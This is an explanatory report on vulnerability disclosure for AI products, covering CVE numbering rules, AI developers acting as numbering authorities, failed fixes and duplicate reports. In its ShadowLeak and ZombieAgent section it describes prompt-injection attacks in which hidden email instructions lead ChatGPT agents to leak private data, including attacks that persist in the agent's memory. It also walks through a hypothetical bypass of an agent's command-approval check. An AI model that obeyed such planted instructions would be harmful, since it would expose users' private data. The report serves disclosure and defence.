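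If Larkfield's agent and a competitor's both include the same open-source library for opening compressed files, and the library has a flaw, one CVE ID covers both products because they share the vulnerable code. When Larkfield updates the library, it must not count the update as a new vulnerability, and its advisory should cite the library's ID. If Larkfield and the library's maintainers are both CNAs and Larkfield's staff find the flaw, they must notify the maintainers and let them decide first whether to assign an ID.

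If the two companies had each written their own code and made the same mistake, each product should get its own ID. The same applies if the CNA can't tell whether they share code. A flaw can also come from a common specification, such as a protocol that several agents use to connect to outside tools. If developers can use the protocol securely, each vulnerable implementation must get its own ID. Otherwise, a single ID must cover them all.

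### Rules that matter for AI products

Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs to base a decision solely on the type of technology, so a CNA cannot refuse an ID merely because a flaw lies in an AI system or a cloud service. It can still refuse on other grounds. Larkfield could argue that an unwanted answer from its model has no effect on security, or that the finder only bypassed an inherently imperfect defence, since CNAs generally should not count such a bypass as a vulnerability.

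Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign an ID if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the CNA and the developer needs to act or assess a risk. Suppose Larkfield repairs only the model, so users have nothing to install. A company whose programmers used the agent for months may still want to check whether an attacker ran commands on their machines during that time. Because that check is a risk assessment, Larkfield should disclose the flaw and assign an ID. Ines could cite the rule, but she couldn't compel Larkfield to follow it.

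Flaws in hosted services can also have CVE records. Rule 5.1.11.1 requires an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag when every known product in the record exists only as a hosted service. Larkfield's agent runs on users' computers, so a record for it would not carry the tag. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* includes CVE-2025-7021, which covers a flaw in Operator, an AI agent that OpenAI offered as a web service. The flaw let an attacker display fake browser controls and capture what the user typed, including passwords.

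Version 4.2.0 added rule 3.2.4.2, under which a CNA must offer finders a way to request IDs without accepting terms that restrict assigning IDs and publishing records. A CNA that offers no such way effectively gives up first refusal, and the finder may go to another CNA. A developer can therefore keep confidentiality terms in its bug bounty, but it can't make the bounty the only way to request an ID. The rule binds the CNA and does not release a finder from an agreement she has already signed.

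### Which AI developers number their own flaws

OpenAI and Anthropic are CNAs for their own products. Google, Microsoft and Meta became CNAs years earlier as makers of conventional software. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who manages vulnerability coordination at CISA, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

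OpenAI's (2025) CVE assignment policy covers security flaws discovered outside the company's standard internal security processes, so it does not commit OpenAI to assigning IDs to flaws its own staff find. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unwanted model behaviour are out of scope, and OpenAI takes reports of them through separate channels. OpenAI generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its servers. A flaw must also be exploitable and, in OpenAI's judgement, an important security issue.

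OpenAI's treatment of server flaws may conflict with the programme's rules. The word "generally" allows OpenAI to make exceptions, and many server flaws require no action from users. But if OpenAI refused an ID solely because a flaw was on its servers, the finder would have good grounds to object under rule 4.2.3, and stronger grounds if customers needed to find out whether the flaw had exposed their data.

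Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope covering software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Callahan presents the designation as a way to formalise the handling of the many flaws that Anthropic's models find in other people's software. That software is outside the quoted scope, so other CNAs still have to assign CVE identifiers to most of those flaws.

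A separate pilot would let AI companies assign CVE IDs to some vulnerabilities they find in other developers' products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is to run initially for six months. People must validate the findings, and a participant may not assign an ID if the product's developer is a CNA. Developers that are not CNAs get 72 hours to obtain an ID through a CNA of their choice. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Board reaffirmed on 19 August that the pilot operates within the existing rules. It left duplicate findings and credit to a follow-up group.

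### When the developer judges its own product

A developer that assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products may prefer to assign few. Kapko's article is about Flock, an American maker of licence-plate cameras, which recently became a CNA. Zach Edwards, a security researcher, described developers that act as their own CNAs as "essentially grading their own homework". Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Kapko that developers make sensible CNAs if they keep accurate records. They know the code, can confirm a flaw and can link it to the affected versions and the fix. But they also write the description and often set the severity score, so an immature developer may misrepresent a flaw, either through ignorance or to play it down.

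Flock had judged several flaws in its devices immaterial because an attacker would need physical access. Moussouris pointed out that the cameras sit on poles on public streets. Flock did submit the flaws to the US National Vulnerability Database, so the two sides agreed that the flaws existed but disagreed about how much they mattered.

These are expert opinions about one company, and they don't show how often developers withhold IDs, which would be hard to measure. Some CNAs have not publicly disclosed a vulnerability in their own products for years, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they had any to disclose. This is even harder to tell with a hosted AI product, because nobody outside the company can test earlier versions.

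### What a finder can do after a refusal

If Larkfield is not a CNA, Ines can ask another organisation for an ID from the start. Wiz, a cloud security company, assigns IDs to flaws reported to it by others if no other CNA covers the product. HiddenLayer (2023), which specialises in AI security, can assign IDs to flaws in third-party software. If Larkfield is a CNA, her options depend on its answer and on whether the flaw is public.

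| Larkfield's answer | The flaw is public | The flaw is still private |
|---|---|---|
| It is not a vulnerability | The Root must decide, and if it disagrees with Larkfield must have another CNA assign an ID | Ines must use the dispute process, which has no fixed time limit in the rules |
| It is a vulnerability, but Larkfield won't assign an ID | The same | Ines may ask a CNA of last resort to assign an ID and publish |
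| No answer | The same, after 72 hours | No specific remedy, though a CNA must respond "in a timely manner" |

Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027, Ines publishes her account and asks Larkfield for an ID. If Larkfield does not respond, its right of first refusal expires at noon on 4 March. If the Root learns of this immediately and agrees with Ines, another CNA must assign the ID by noon on 7 March.

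A real case may take longer. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January, the 72-hour period for assigning an ID is meant to start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. Under the written rule for public flaws, the period starts when the Root learns of the refusal, and the August revision lists no change to that rule. Because the parties often disagree about whether the flaw is a vulnerability, the January reading would leave many contested cases without a firm time limit.

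The Board discussed a dispute of this kind, in which a developer that was a CNA did not at first regard a researcher's report as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE and, after further discussion, published the record itself.

While a flaw is private, a finder who disputes the denial of a CVE ID starts with the CNA and can appeal to its Root, then to the Top-Level Root and finally to a council of Roots. The CVE Program (2022) set out this order in its first dispute policy, and VulDB, a vulnerability database, lists a second version in force since July 2025. Red Hat, a software company and Root, lists slow replies and refusal to assign an ID as possible grounds for complaint. Version 4.2.0 removed the need for a dispute when the developer agrees that the vulnerability exists but declines to assign it an ID.

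MITRE is the CNA of last resort for its part of the programme. After a valid dispute, it can assign an ID to a flaw within another CNA's scope. MITRE observes that such disputes are common when a CNA has a "bug bar", which means it assigns IDs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. OpenAI's requirement that a flaw be important appears to be a bug bar. Requests that reach MITRE through a dispute join its ordinary queue, which is hard to reconcile with a 72-hour limit.

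MITRE does not act as a coordinator, and it won't publish a CVE record until the essential details are public. A finder whose bounty agreement forbids publication could therefore win the dispute and still have no published record to show users.

Some refusals to assign an ID are reasonable. The developer who posts as bagder described an escalation from MITRE over a report that the team behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, did not think deserved an ID. Another commenter in the discussion complained that everyone wants a CVE to list on their CV.

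### What a CVE ID does for users

Many organisations use scanners that list the software on their computers and compare it with CVE records. If a record names Larkfield's agent and the first repaired version, a scanner can flag every computer that still has an older version. CNAs must name an affected product but are only advised to identify the fixed versions, so a valid record may be of little use to a scanner. A scanner on a user's computer also cannot inspect a hosted service. The main use of a CVE record for a hosted service is to alert customers that they may need to check for harm.

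CVE IDs also help governments direct patching. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. On 1 July 2026 it added CVE-2026-45659, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, and gave federal civilian agencies until 4 July to fix it, as *Policy Pulse* reports. Microsoft had released the patch in May.

A vulnerability can get a CVE ID without the severity scores and other data that help users decide what to patch first. The US standards agency NIST has long added such data, but in April 2026 it said it would do so only for flaws that are listed in CISA's catalogue or that affect critical software or software the federal government uses, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026). MITRE's own records tend to lack these details because compiling them for another company's product takes a lot of work. A finder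 who turns to MITRE after a refusal may get an ID that users' tools give little weight.

A CVE ID doesn't prove that a flaw is serious, that anyone has exploited it, that a fix exists or even that everyone accepts the flaw as real. A CNA can mark a record as disputed and leave it in the catalogue with an explanation, but it rejects a record if it concludes that there was no vulnerability. The developer doesn't have to agree either. For example, flyingpenguin points to flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that have CVE IDs although Anthropic closed the report as "Informative".

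Software without a CVE record may still be vulnerable. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 2 November 2026, only 230 had CVE records and 503 had advisories on GitHub. Some of the rest were presumably under embargo or not real flaws. But some maintainers had released fixes without an advisory, and a scanner that relies on CVE records cannot alert users to those fixes.

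## What is owed when a fix is incomplete

A CVE record can also make a computer look safe when it isn't. If the record lists Larkfield's agent as fixed in version 3.2, a scanner will pass every computer running 3.2, even if the fix doesn't work. In TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative seeing an increase in failed patches*, Brian Gorenc, who then ran ZDI, warns that attackers who study an incomplete patch can still use the flaw, while the company that installed the patch believes it has solved the problem.

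### How a fix fails

The table shows four ways a fix can fail, using one of the bugs Ines found. In this bug, Larkfield's agent asks for approval of only the first of several commands that arrive together.

| How the fix fails | What Larkfield changes | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks only the reported example | The agent refuses the exact pair of commands in Ines's report | Other pairs still run |
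| It leaves the root cause | The agent accepts no more than two commands at once | It still checks only the first |
| It misses another code path or product | The main program checks every command | Larkfield's plug-in for a code editor has its own copy of the old check |
| It adds a new flaw | Engineers rewrite the whole check | The new check fails on very long commands and lets them through |

These types overlap, since a patch that blocks one example usually also leaves the root cause in place. When Project Zero revised its policy for 2020, Willis complained that developers too often "papered over the cracks" without looking for variants or the root cause. Attackers could then make small changes to an exploit and keep using it.

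A flaw can also return after a sound repair, for instance if an engineer merges old code into a later version. This is called a regression. Ines's test would pass on version 3.2 and fail on 3.4, so she could miss the regression if she tested only once.

### How a finder checks a fix

Ines should test the version that users receive, which may differ from a preview Larkfield sent her. She first repeats her demonstration on the old version to make sure her set-up still works, then runs it on the new one. If the demonstration succeeds on the new version, the fix has failed outright.

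If it doesn't succeed, she changes one thing at a time, trying a different pair of commands, a longer batch and the plug-in. If the code is public, she can read the patch to see which cases the engineers considered. She also checks that the fix hasn't introduced a new vulnerability, and records the version and settings for each test so that Larkfield can repeat it. This can be quick. Gorenc told TechTarget that researchers sometimes submit a way around a patch within hours of its release.

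When a variant works, Ines has to decide whether the fix was incomplete or she has found a separate flaw. She can ask whether a proper repair of the original flaw would have stopped the variant. Checking every command would have stopped any pair, so a second working pair means the fix was incomplete. That repair would not have stopped the other bug she found, which lets a project's settings file turn the check off, so that bug needs its own report and an ordinary deadline. Larkfield may disagree with her about a borderline case, and under some policies the answer determines how long it has to respond.

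Hosted products are harder to retest because Ines can't keep the old version for comparison or see when the company changes the new one. She therefore needs to record the date and time of every attempt. A model may also respond differently to the same input, so one failed attack is weak evidence of a repair.

### Three rules for disclosing a flaw again

Re-disclosure, like the original disclosure, starts with a private report to the developer. The public should then learn that the earlier fix did not work, because people who read the first advisory were told that installing it would make them safe. Finders widely accept both steps, but they have no common rule on how long to give the developer or whether the flaw needs a new identifier.

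Project Zero's researchers used to decide case by case whether to file an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. Willis explained that under the 2020 policy, they report the details to the developer and add them to the existing report, which may already be public, without setting a new deadline. Willis (2021) kept this rule for any variant of a bug the team had already reported. Willis (2025) does not repeat the rule but keeps the 90+30 policy it belonged to, so the rule probably still applies.

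A developer can correct a mistake in a fix privately only until the original report becomes public. In 2020, Project Zero kept reports private for the full 90 days by default, so a fix on day 20 left 70 days to find and repair any mistake, while a fix on day 85 left five. Since 2021, the team has waited 30 days after the fix to publish in both cases. Willis acknowledged that withholding details makes it harder for outsiders to test patches and find variants.

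ZDI sends a new report with a shorter deadline than its usual 120 days. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced three periods, and the Zero Day Initiative still uses them:

- 30 days for a critical flaw that attackers are exploiting or are about to exploit
- 60 days for a critical or high-severity flaw if the first patch gives some protection and exploitation is not imminent
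- 90 days for any other flaw that results from a faulty patch

Read literally, this list gives a high-severity flaw that attackers are already exploiting 90 days, because it does not qualify for the 30-day or 60-day period. That is longer than a flaw of the same severity gets when nobody is attacking it and the first patch partly works. Gorenc's announcement said the 90-day period was for cases where ZDI expected no imminent exploitation, so this looks like loose drafting, and ZDI may well use its discretion.

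The CVE Program deals only with numbering. Under rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability and may give it a new ID, or it may use an existing ID, but the rule requires none of this.

Older guidance from the CVE Program, last revised in November 2014, was firmer. The program told CNAs to assign separate IDs when one flaw resulted from an incomplete fix for another, or when the fix had introduced a new flaw. Regressions generally got a new ID too. The reason was that users and their tools would already have linked the old ID to the old versions and applied the patch, so a new ID served as a "signal" that they had to do something else.

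### One failed fix under each rule

Suppose a finder reports a flaw to Larkfield on 1 March 2027. Larkfield releases a fix in version 3.2 on 10 April, and the full technical details become public on 10 May. On 20 May the finder discovers that the flaw can still be exploited in 3.2 and tells Larkfield the same day. The table shows when the new details would become public if Larkfield never released a second fix.

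| Rule | What happens next | Publication date |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | The team adds the details to a report that is already public | 20 May |
| ZDI, critical and under attack | A 30-day deadline begins | 19 June |
| ZDI, critical or high severity with partial protection | A 60-day deadline begins | 19 July |
| ZDI, other cases | A 90-day deadline begins | 18 August |
| CVE Program | The CNA chooses between a new ID and the old one | No date set |

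If the finder had noticed the problem on 20 April, Project Zero's report would still have been private. Willis does not say whether the team would then have published on 10 May, 30 days after the faulty fix, or treated the flaw as unfixed and waited until the original deadline of 30 May. Larkfield would have had either 20 or 40 days to correct its mistake.

Project Zero's rule gives Larkfield a strong reason to get the first patch right, because a careless patch earns no extra time. Asking the finder to test a patch before release takes little effort and lowers the risk of a failed fix. But if the patch fails anyway, users bear much of the harm, because attackers can read about a working variant before anyone can install a repair. The harm is greatest for flaws like Ines's, which take little skill to exploit.

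ZDI's rule protects users better and removes most of the incentive to release a weak patch. If every faulty patch started a new 120-day deadline, a developer could release a superficial patch on day 120 and have until day 240 to fix the flaw properly. Under ZDI's shorter periods of 30, 60 or 90 days, the developer has until day 150, 180 or 210, assuming the finder notices the failure at once. The periods don't get shorter if the second patch fails too.

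The effect of the CVE rule depends on whether Larkfield keeps the old ID or uses a new one. Suppose it releases a proper fix in version 3.3 on 12 July. If it keeps the old ID, it should update the record to list 3.3 as the repaired version. A scanner that reloads the record would then flag computers running 3.2, but an administrator who closed the task for that ID in April might never reopen it. A new ID would create a new task.

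A new ID can also confuse users if nobody explains it. The old record would still list 3.2 as repaired, and the new one could look like an unrelated bug. The CVE Program recommends that CNAs correct materially wrong records and, where it would help, explain how IDs and fixes relate. A new ID, a corrected old record and a link between them would be clearest for users. Larkfield might prefer to edit the old record quietly, since a second ID would draw attention to its failed first patch. The finder could ask for a new ID but could not cite a rule that requires one.

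### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that many Java programs use to write logs. In late November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported that an attacker could take control of a program by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The flaw became public on 10 December as CVE-2021-44228, better known as Log4Shell. Attackers were already exploiting it when the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the library, told users to install version 2.15.0.

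Log4j 2.15.0 restricted the feature attackers were abusing, but in some non-default configurations text they supplied could still reach it. On 14 December Apache disclosed the remaining flaw as CVE-2021-45046 and directed users to version 2.16.0, which turned the feature off by default. A temporary setting that Apache had recommended for the original flaw did not protect against this one.

The new ID was useful because a company that had checked its computers for CVE-2021-44228 would have considered Log4j 2.15.0 safe. But users also needed to know how severe the second flaw was. Apache at first said it could only make a program stop responding, and scored its severity at 3.7 out of 10. Within days, Apache raised the score to 9.0 after researchers showed that attackers could run their own code in some cases. Anyone who had postponed the update because of the low score had to reconsider.

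By 18 December Apache had released version 2.17.0 to fix another flaw, so careful administrators had updated the library three times in just over a week. Gorenc lists such repeated work among the costs of bad patches. A bad patch may also make people reluctant to install the next one. Dustin Childs, ZDI's communications manager, gave TechTarget the example of PrintNightmare, a Windows flaw whose patch was easy to circumvent and stopped many printers from working. Some administrators later said they did not trust new patches because they could not risk breaking printing again.

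### How often fixes fail

The most frequently cited estimate comes from Childs, who told IT Brew reporter Hurley in 2022 that 10% to 20% of the bugs ZDI bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. Gorenc expected ZDI to disclose about 1,700 vulnerabilities that year. If the same share applied, 170 to 340 of them would have resulted from such patches.

The 10% to 20% is a share of the bugs ZDI buys, not of all patches. Suppose developers release 1,000 patches and ZDI buys 100 bugs, 15 of them each bypassing a different patch. Faulty patches then account for 15% of the purchases, but only 1.5% of the patches are known to have failed. Researchers who sell to ZDI may also look for faulty patches deliberately, since a patch shows them where to start. Childs gave the range from memory, in an interview about ZDI's new deadlines, and did not explain how ZDI had counted. But he had an unusually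 broad view, because ZDI deals with many developers.

Google's Maddie Stone examined zero-days that attackers had been caught using. She found that six of the 24 from 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public, and that 17 of the 41 from 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws. These figures show that incomplete fixes and missed variants matter in real attacks. But they cover only detected attacks, and they overstate the share caused by failed fixes in the strict sense, because a variant may sit in code that the original patch was never meant to cover.

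Neither set of figures covers AI products separately. Gorenc promised in 2022 that ZDI would track failed patches more closely and adjust its deadlines based on the results. The three periods he announced then are the same today.

### Could a shorter deadline produce another bad patch?

If haste caused the first failure, giving the developer even less time could cause another. Willis wrote that Project Zero's own deadlines, by pushing for faster patches, might make superficial ones more common. Jerry Murphy of the research firm Nemertes told Hurley that developers skip full testing because people need the fix immediately. Testers are also scarce. In a 2021 survey by the software company JetBrains, 44% of respondents said they had fewer than one quality-assurance engineer for every ten developers.

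ZDI's record doesn't show whether this worry is justified. Gorenc says that cutting the standard deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time developers took to release fixes, but he gives no figures on whether those fixes worked. In the same announcement he complains that patch quality has fallen in recent years, though that doesn't prove the shorter deadline was the cause. Childs blamed companies for moving engineers from existing products to the next version, and a longer deadline would not reverse that.

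If the engineers overlooked a code path, a second patch will probably take less time than the first. The developer has already reproduced the flaw, found the relevant code and set up a way to test it, and the new report shows exactly what the first patch missed. But if the first patch was superficial because a real repair meant redesigning part of the product, most of the work still lies ahead. ZDI bases its deadlines on the danger to users, not on how much work remains.

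The developer can protect users before finishing the redesign. The Zero Day Initiative accepts a new patch "or other corrective measure", so while Larkfield rewrites the approval check, it could make its agent run one command at a time. Apache similarly turned off the dangerous feature in Log4j. Users lose some convenience, but engineers don't have to guess under pressure which inputs an attacker will try next.

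On balance, a 30-day deadline is reasonable when attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw, provided disabling a feature counts as a response. The deadline is harder to justify for less urgent flaws, where having the finder test the second patch before release would probably help more than shortening the deadline by another month. Google Project Zero already offers this testing and often suggests a patch itself.

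### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two reports from Radware, which sells security products, including protection for AI agents, show how the problem arises in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers and analyses material for the user. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send private information to an attacker. The user did not have to click anything, and the agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, where a customer's own security tools could not see it.

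Radware (2026) then announced ZombieAgent, which could also leak private data. It could store malicious instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so the leak continued in later conversations. The ShadowLeak dates come from the timeline in Paganini's *ShadowLeak*, and the ZombieAgent dates come from Radware's *ZombieAgent*.

| Step | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Radware reports the flaw through Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
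| Bugcrowd passes the report to OpenAI | 19 June | 30 September, after reproducing the attack |
| OpenAI fixes the flaw | Early August | 16 December |
| Radware publishes | 18 September | 8 January 2026 |

OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August but did not tell Radware until 3 September, when it acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved. Earlier notice would have let Radware begin testing the fix about a month sooner. Radware reported ZombieAgent eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. In late October, Radware asked for an update and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again, but the timeline shows no reply from OpenAI before the December fix.

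Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) reports an attack that got around the protections OpenAI had introduced against ShadowLeak. OpenAI had restricted how ChatGPT could use web links, and Radware found a way to leak data without breaking that restriction. On this account, the ShadowLeak fix blocked one method of getting data out but left the root cause in place, which is that the model can mistake text in an email for an instruction from its user.

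However, parts of ZombieAgent would count as separate flaws rather than as a failed fix, because it also abused ChatGPT's memory and worked beyond Deep Research. Radware itself describes several new vulnerabilities. Radware has a commercial reason to portray OpenAI's protections as inadequate, but Bugcrowd reproduced the attack, which supports Radware's claim that it worked.

The choice of re-disclosure rule would have greatly affected when Radware could publish details of the workaround. Under Project Zero's rule, Radware could have added them to the public ShadowLeak report on 26 September, 81 days before OpenAI fixed the workaround. Anyone able to send an email could then have tried the attack. ZDI's deadlines would have fallen on 26 October, 25 November or 25 December, and OpenAI's fix would have met only the last. Radware instead published the details 23 days after the fix.

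Waiting kept the method from attackers, but it also left customers with outdated information. They could read in September that OpenAI had resolved ShadowLeak, and Radware did not publicly correct this for the next 104 days. Customers could not patch OpenAI's servers, but they could have disconnected their email accounts from ChatGPT if they had known. A short notice without technical details, saying that the fix was being investigated again, would have given them that choice. Project Zero's early notices about new reports could serve as a model. A CVE record might not have helped, because OpenAI generally does not assign IDs to problems on its own servers.

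OpenAI has since described a broader defence. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published 20 days after Radware announced ZombieAgent, covers leaks through web links as a general class of attack. The company's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, a system that checks whether information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

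This approach targets the leak itself, so an attacker can't defeat it just by rewording the hidden instructions. OpenAI designed it for cases where an attacker has already persuaded the agent, so it limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the protection and may leave it out of their products. A finder checking the fix would therefore need to test every ChatGPT product that can open a link, not just the one in the original report.

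## When a report matches an issue the developer already knows

A developer can also respond to a report by saying that it already knew about the issue. Suppose Ines tells Larkfield on 1 March 2027 that a project's settings file can turn off the approval check in Larkfield's agent. A week later, Larkfield closes her report as an internal duplicate, which means its own staff had already recorded the issue. Their ticket is dated 2 November 2026. Ines can't see the ticket, so she doesn't know whether it describes the same flaw, how far the fix has progressed or whether anyone plans to tell users.

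### How triage staff decide that two reports match

Triage staff compare the two reports' root causes and affected components, and ask whether one fix would remove both problems. Anderson's *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports* advises companies that use the bug bounty platform Intigriti to ask whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework*, a voluntary guide for developers that run bounties on HackerOne, gives much the same test.

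Comparing components alone can mislead. If the November ticket describes the other bug Ines found in the approval check, which involves batches of commands, the two issues share a component but need separate repairs, so her report is new. Conversely, in one of HackerOne's examples, two finders access other people's data through different web addresses, but both addresses skip the same ownership check, so one change repairs both.

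Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* describes a website with 50 pages that need a defence against forged requests. If the defence is missing everywhere, turning it on will probably fix all 50, so the first report earns the reward and the rest are duplicates. If 45 pages have it and five do not, each of the five is a separate finding. Bugcrowd does not accept a filter in front of the application as a shared fix, because the vulnerable code is still there and finders often get around such filters.

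A developer can also widen a fix after reading the new report. Larkfield could add Ines's example to the November ticket, repair both problems in one release and then accurately say that the release fixed both. A fairer test is whether the repair Larkfield had planned before 1 March would have stopped her example. HackerOne uses a similar test, asking for evidence that predates the report and refers to the same root cause.

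The finder's reputation may also affect the outcome. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025), a study of invalid bug bounty reports, found that finders with higher reputations tended to get better outcomes in borderline cases. It did not look at internal duplicates separately, but they often require similar judgement.

### Payment and credit

HackerOne's *Report States* defines a duplicate as an issue that someone has already reported or that the developer's team already knew about. HackerOne lets the developer decide on any reward, but its framework recommends a bonus if a duplicate leads to a practical change, such as an earlier fix.

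Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* are stricter. A finder qualifies for a reward only by being the first to alert the developer to a previously unknown issue, and only if the report triggers a change to code or configuration. An internal duplicate fails the first condition. Yet Bugcrowd's guide to duplicates says that developers who "touch the code" because of a report should "pay the bug". If Larkfield's engineers had ignored their ticket for four months and started work only because of Ines's report, the guide would support paying her, but the terms would not. The terms are the legal document, although a developer's own programme rules override them.

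Microsoft once paid 10% of the normal reward for a flaw its staff already knew about. Microsoft (2019) raised this to the full amount for the first outside report, explaining that it was useful to learn what outsiders could find. That report is still eligible if Microsoft has not yet released a fix. Later reports of the same flaw earn nothing unless they add information, so a finder can't collect more money by having friends report it too. Because the first outside finder is eligible for payment either way, Microsoft saves no money by claiming it already knew about a new flaw.

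Google's older guidance to finders, *Duplicates*, describes the more familiar case, in which someone else reported the bug days, hours or, once, seconds earlier. Other companies treat bugs they found themselves the same way. Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, marks a report as a duplicate if it already knew of the flaw from its own tests.

Credit doesn't always depend on payment. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* allow public recognition for the first person to report a valid flaw, and define a report as an outside finder's description. Read literally, that definition excludes an internal ticket, so Ines would still count as the first to report. HackerOne's reputation system, however, gives seven points for a resolved report and only two for a duplicate of one. Microsoft may publicly recognise anyone it has awarded a bounty, which can include the finder of a flaw already known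 internally.

### Permission to publish

On HackerOne, closing a report as a duplicate can change what happens when the developer doesn't respond to a request to publish it. Under the platform's default setting, a finder can ask to publish a resolved report, and it becomes public within 30 days if nobody objects. Publishing a duplicate requires both sides to agree, but if the developer ignores the request for 180 days despite monthly reminders, the finder may publish anyway, unless the programme's policy forbids it. The finder does not have this last resort if the developer refuses the request, and some programmes do not allow disclosure at all.

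On Bugcrowd, labelling a report a duplicate makes little difference to whether the researcher may disclose it. Bugcrowd's terms treat every submission, explicitly including duplicates, as the developer's confidential information unless the programme's rules differ. Even under Bugcrowd's coordinated disclosure option, researchers need the developer's permission to disclose a report, whether or not it was valid.

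Microsoft's bounty terms of 20 November 2026 require finders to keep a flaw confidential until the company fixes it, and then to withhold for another 30 days any details that would help attackers. A finder who sets a deadline for the fix at any stage forfeits the bounty. Ines could therefore either set a disclosure deadline or be paid for a flaw Microsoft already knew about, but not both.

Google lets finders ask to publish their reports but reserves the right to refuse. Reports about its Chrome browser become public automatically 14 weeks after Google closes the bug as fixed. If Google applies the same rule to bugs its own staff recorded, a finder could eventually compare their report with Google's.

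### Four questions behind one label

Ines might read "duplicate" as the end of the matter, but the label runs together four questions:

- Who found the flaw first?
- Will the finder be paid?
- Does the finder's deadline still run?
- Must the developer tell users?

A common-sense view is that an internal duplicate settles only the first two. The written rules support much of this, with exceptions in both directions.

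The label records Larkfield's claim to have found the flaw first. Dated evidence would support that claim if the ticket describes the same flaw. Even if the claim is true, the label doesn't always determine whether the reporter is paid, because programmes differ. Bugcrowd's terms rule out payment, Microsoft's do not, and HackerOne leaves the choice to the developer.

If the finder has signed no confidentiality terms, the disclosure deadline still applies when the developer already knows about the flaw. Google Project Zero makes no exception to its 90-day deadline for such flaws. Project Zero says it has deadlines because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers, and that reason also applies to an internal duplicate, which at least two parties have already found. In *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*, Barlow (2025) similarly tells Intigriti's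 customers that duplicates can reveal a flaw that is easy to find and deserves higher priority.

By 1 March, Larkfield's engineers have had 119 days to work on the repair, more than Project Zero gives a developer that has never heard of the flaw. This weakens any objection from Larkfield that publication would disrupt their work. Even so, none of the finders' policies counts the time before the report against the developer, so Larkfield still gets a full period from the date of Ines's report.

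A finder who reported through a bounty platform is in a weaker position, because the contract may stop her from publishing when her deadline passes. Under HackerOne's framework, developers should respect a finder's right to publish after an agreed period, typically 90 days, with no exception for duplicates. But its disclosure standards require the developer's agreement before a finder discloses a duplicate.

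The duty to tell users does not depend on who found the flaw. The CVE Program's recommendations on disclosure make no exception for flaws that a developer's own staff found. If the recommendations applied when Larkfield discovered the flaw in November, they still apply in March. Ines's plan to publish is another reason to assign a CVE ID.

A developer's own policy can be narrower. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to assigning IDs to flaws its own staff find, so a flaw that staff found first and an outsider reported later might not get one. In that case, the label could also indirectly determine the answer to the fourth question.

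### Five kinds of known issue

A developer may say it "knew" about a flaw it fixed last year, one it is fixing now or one it has decided to leave alone. The table separates these cases. "Written" means at least one published rule or recommendation covers the answer directly, and "inferred" means the answer has to be derived from such rules or recommendations. The entries on publication assume that the finder has not agreed to stricter terms.

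| What the developer knew | What the finder can expect | What the developer should do | What users can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and released before the report | Usually no reward (written); may publish 30 days after the fix (written) | Name the repaired version (inferred) | An advisory if they need to act (written), even if the developer first released the fix silently (inferred) |
| Fixed but not released | A reward in some programmes (written); the deadline still runs (written) | Let the finder test the fix (written) and give a release date (inferred) | A fix, with an advisory if they need to act (written) |
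| Known and unfixed | A reward in some programmes (written); the deadline still runs (written) | Show dated evidence (written) and reconsider the flaw's priority (written) | Details when the deadline passes, even without a fix (written) |
| Accepted as a risk | Usually no reward (inferred); may publish at once (written) | Explain the decision (inferred) and list the issue publicly (written) | A description of the risk and any way to reduce it (inferred) |
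| Merely similar | A separate reward (written) and a separate deadline (inferred) | Make a separate repair (written) | A separate CVE ID if the flaw needs one (written) |

If Larkfield fixed the flaw before 1 March, Ines was probably testing an old version. She should repeat the test on the current one and look for an advisory. If there isn't one, Larkfield's reply may be the first anyone outside the company has heard of an earlier update containing a security fix. Other users may be running the old version for the same reason she was.

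An unreleased fix does not protect users, but it weakens Larkfield's case for a long embargo because most of the engineering is done.

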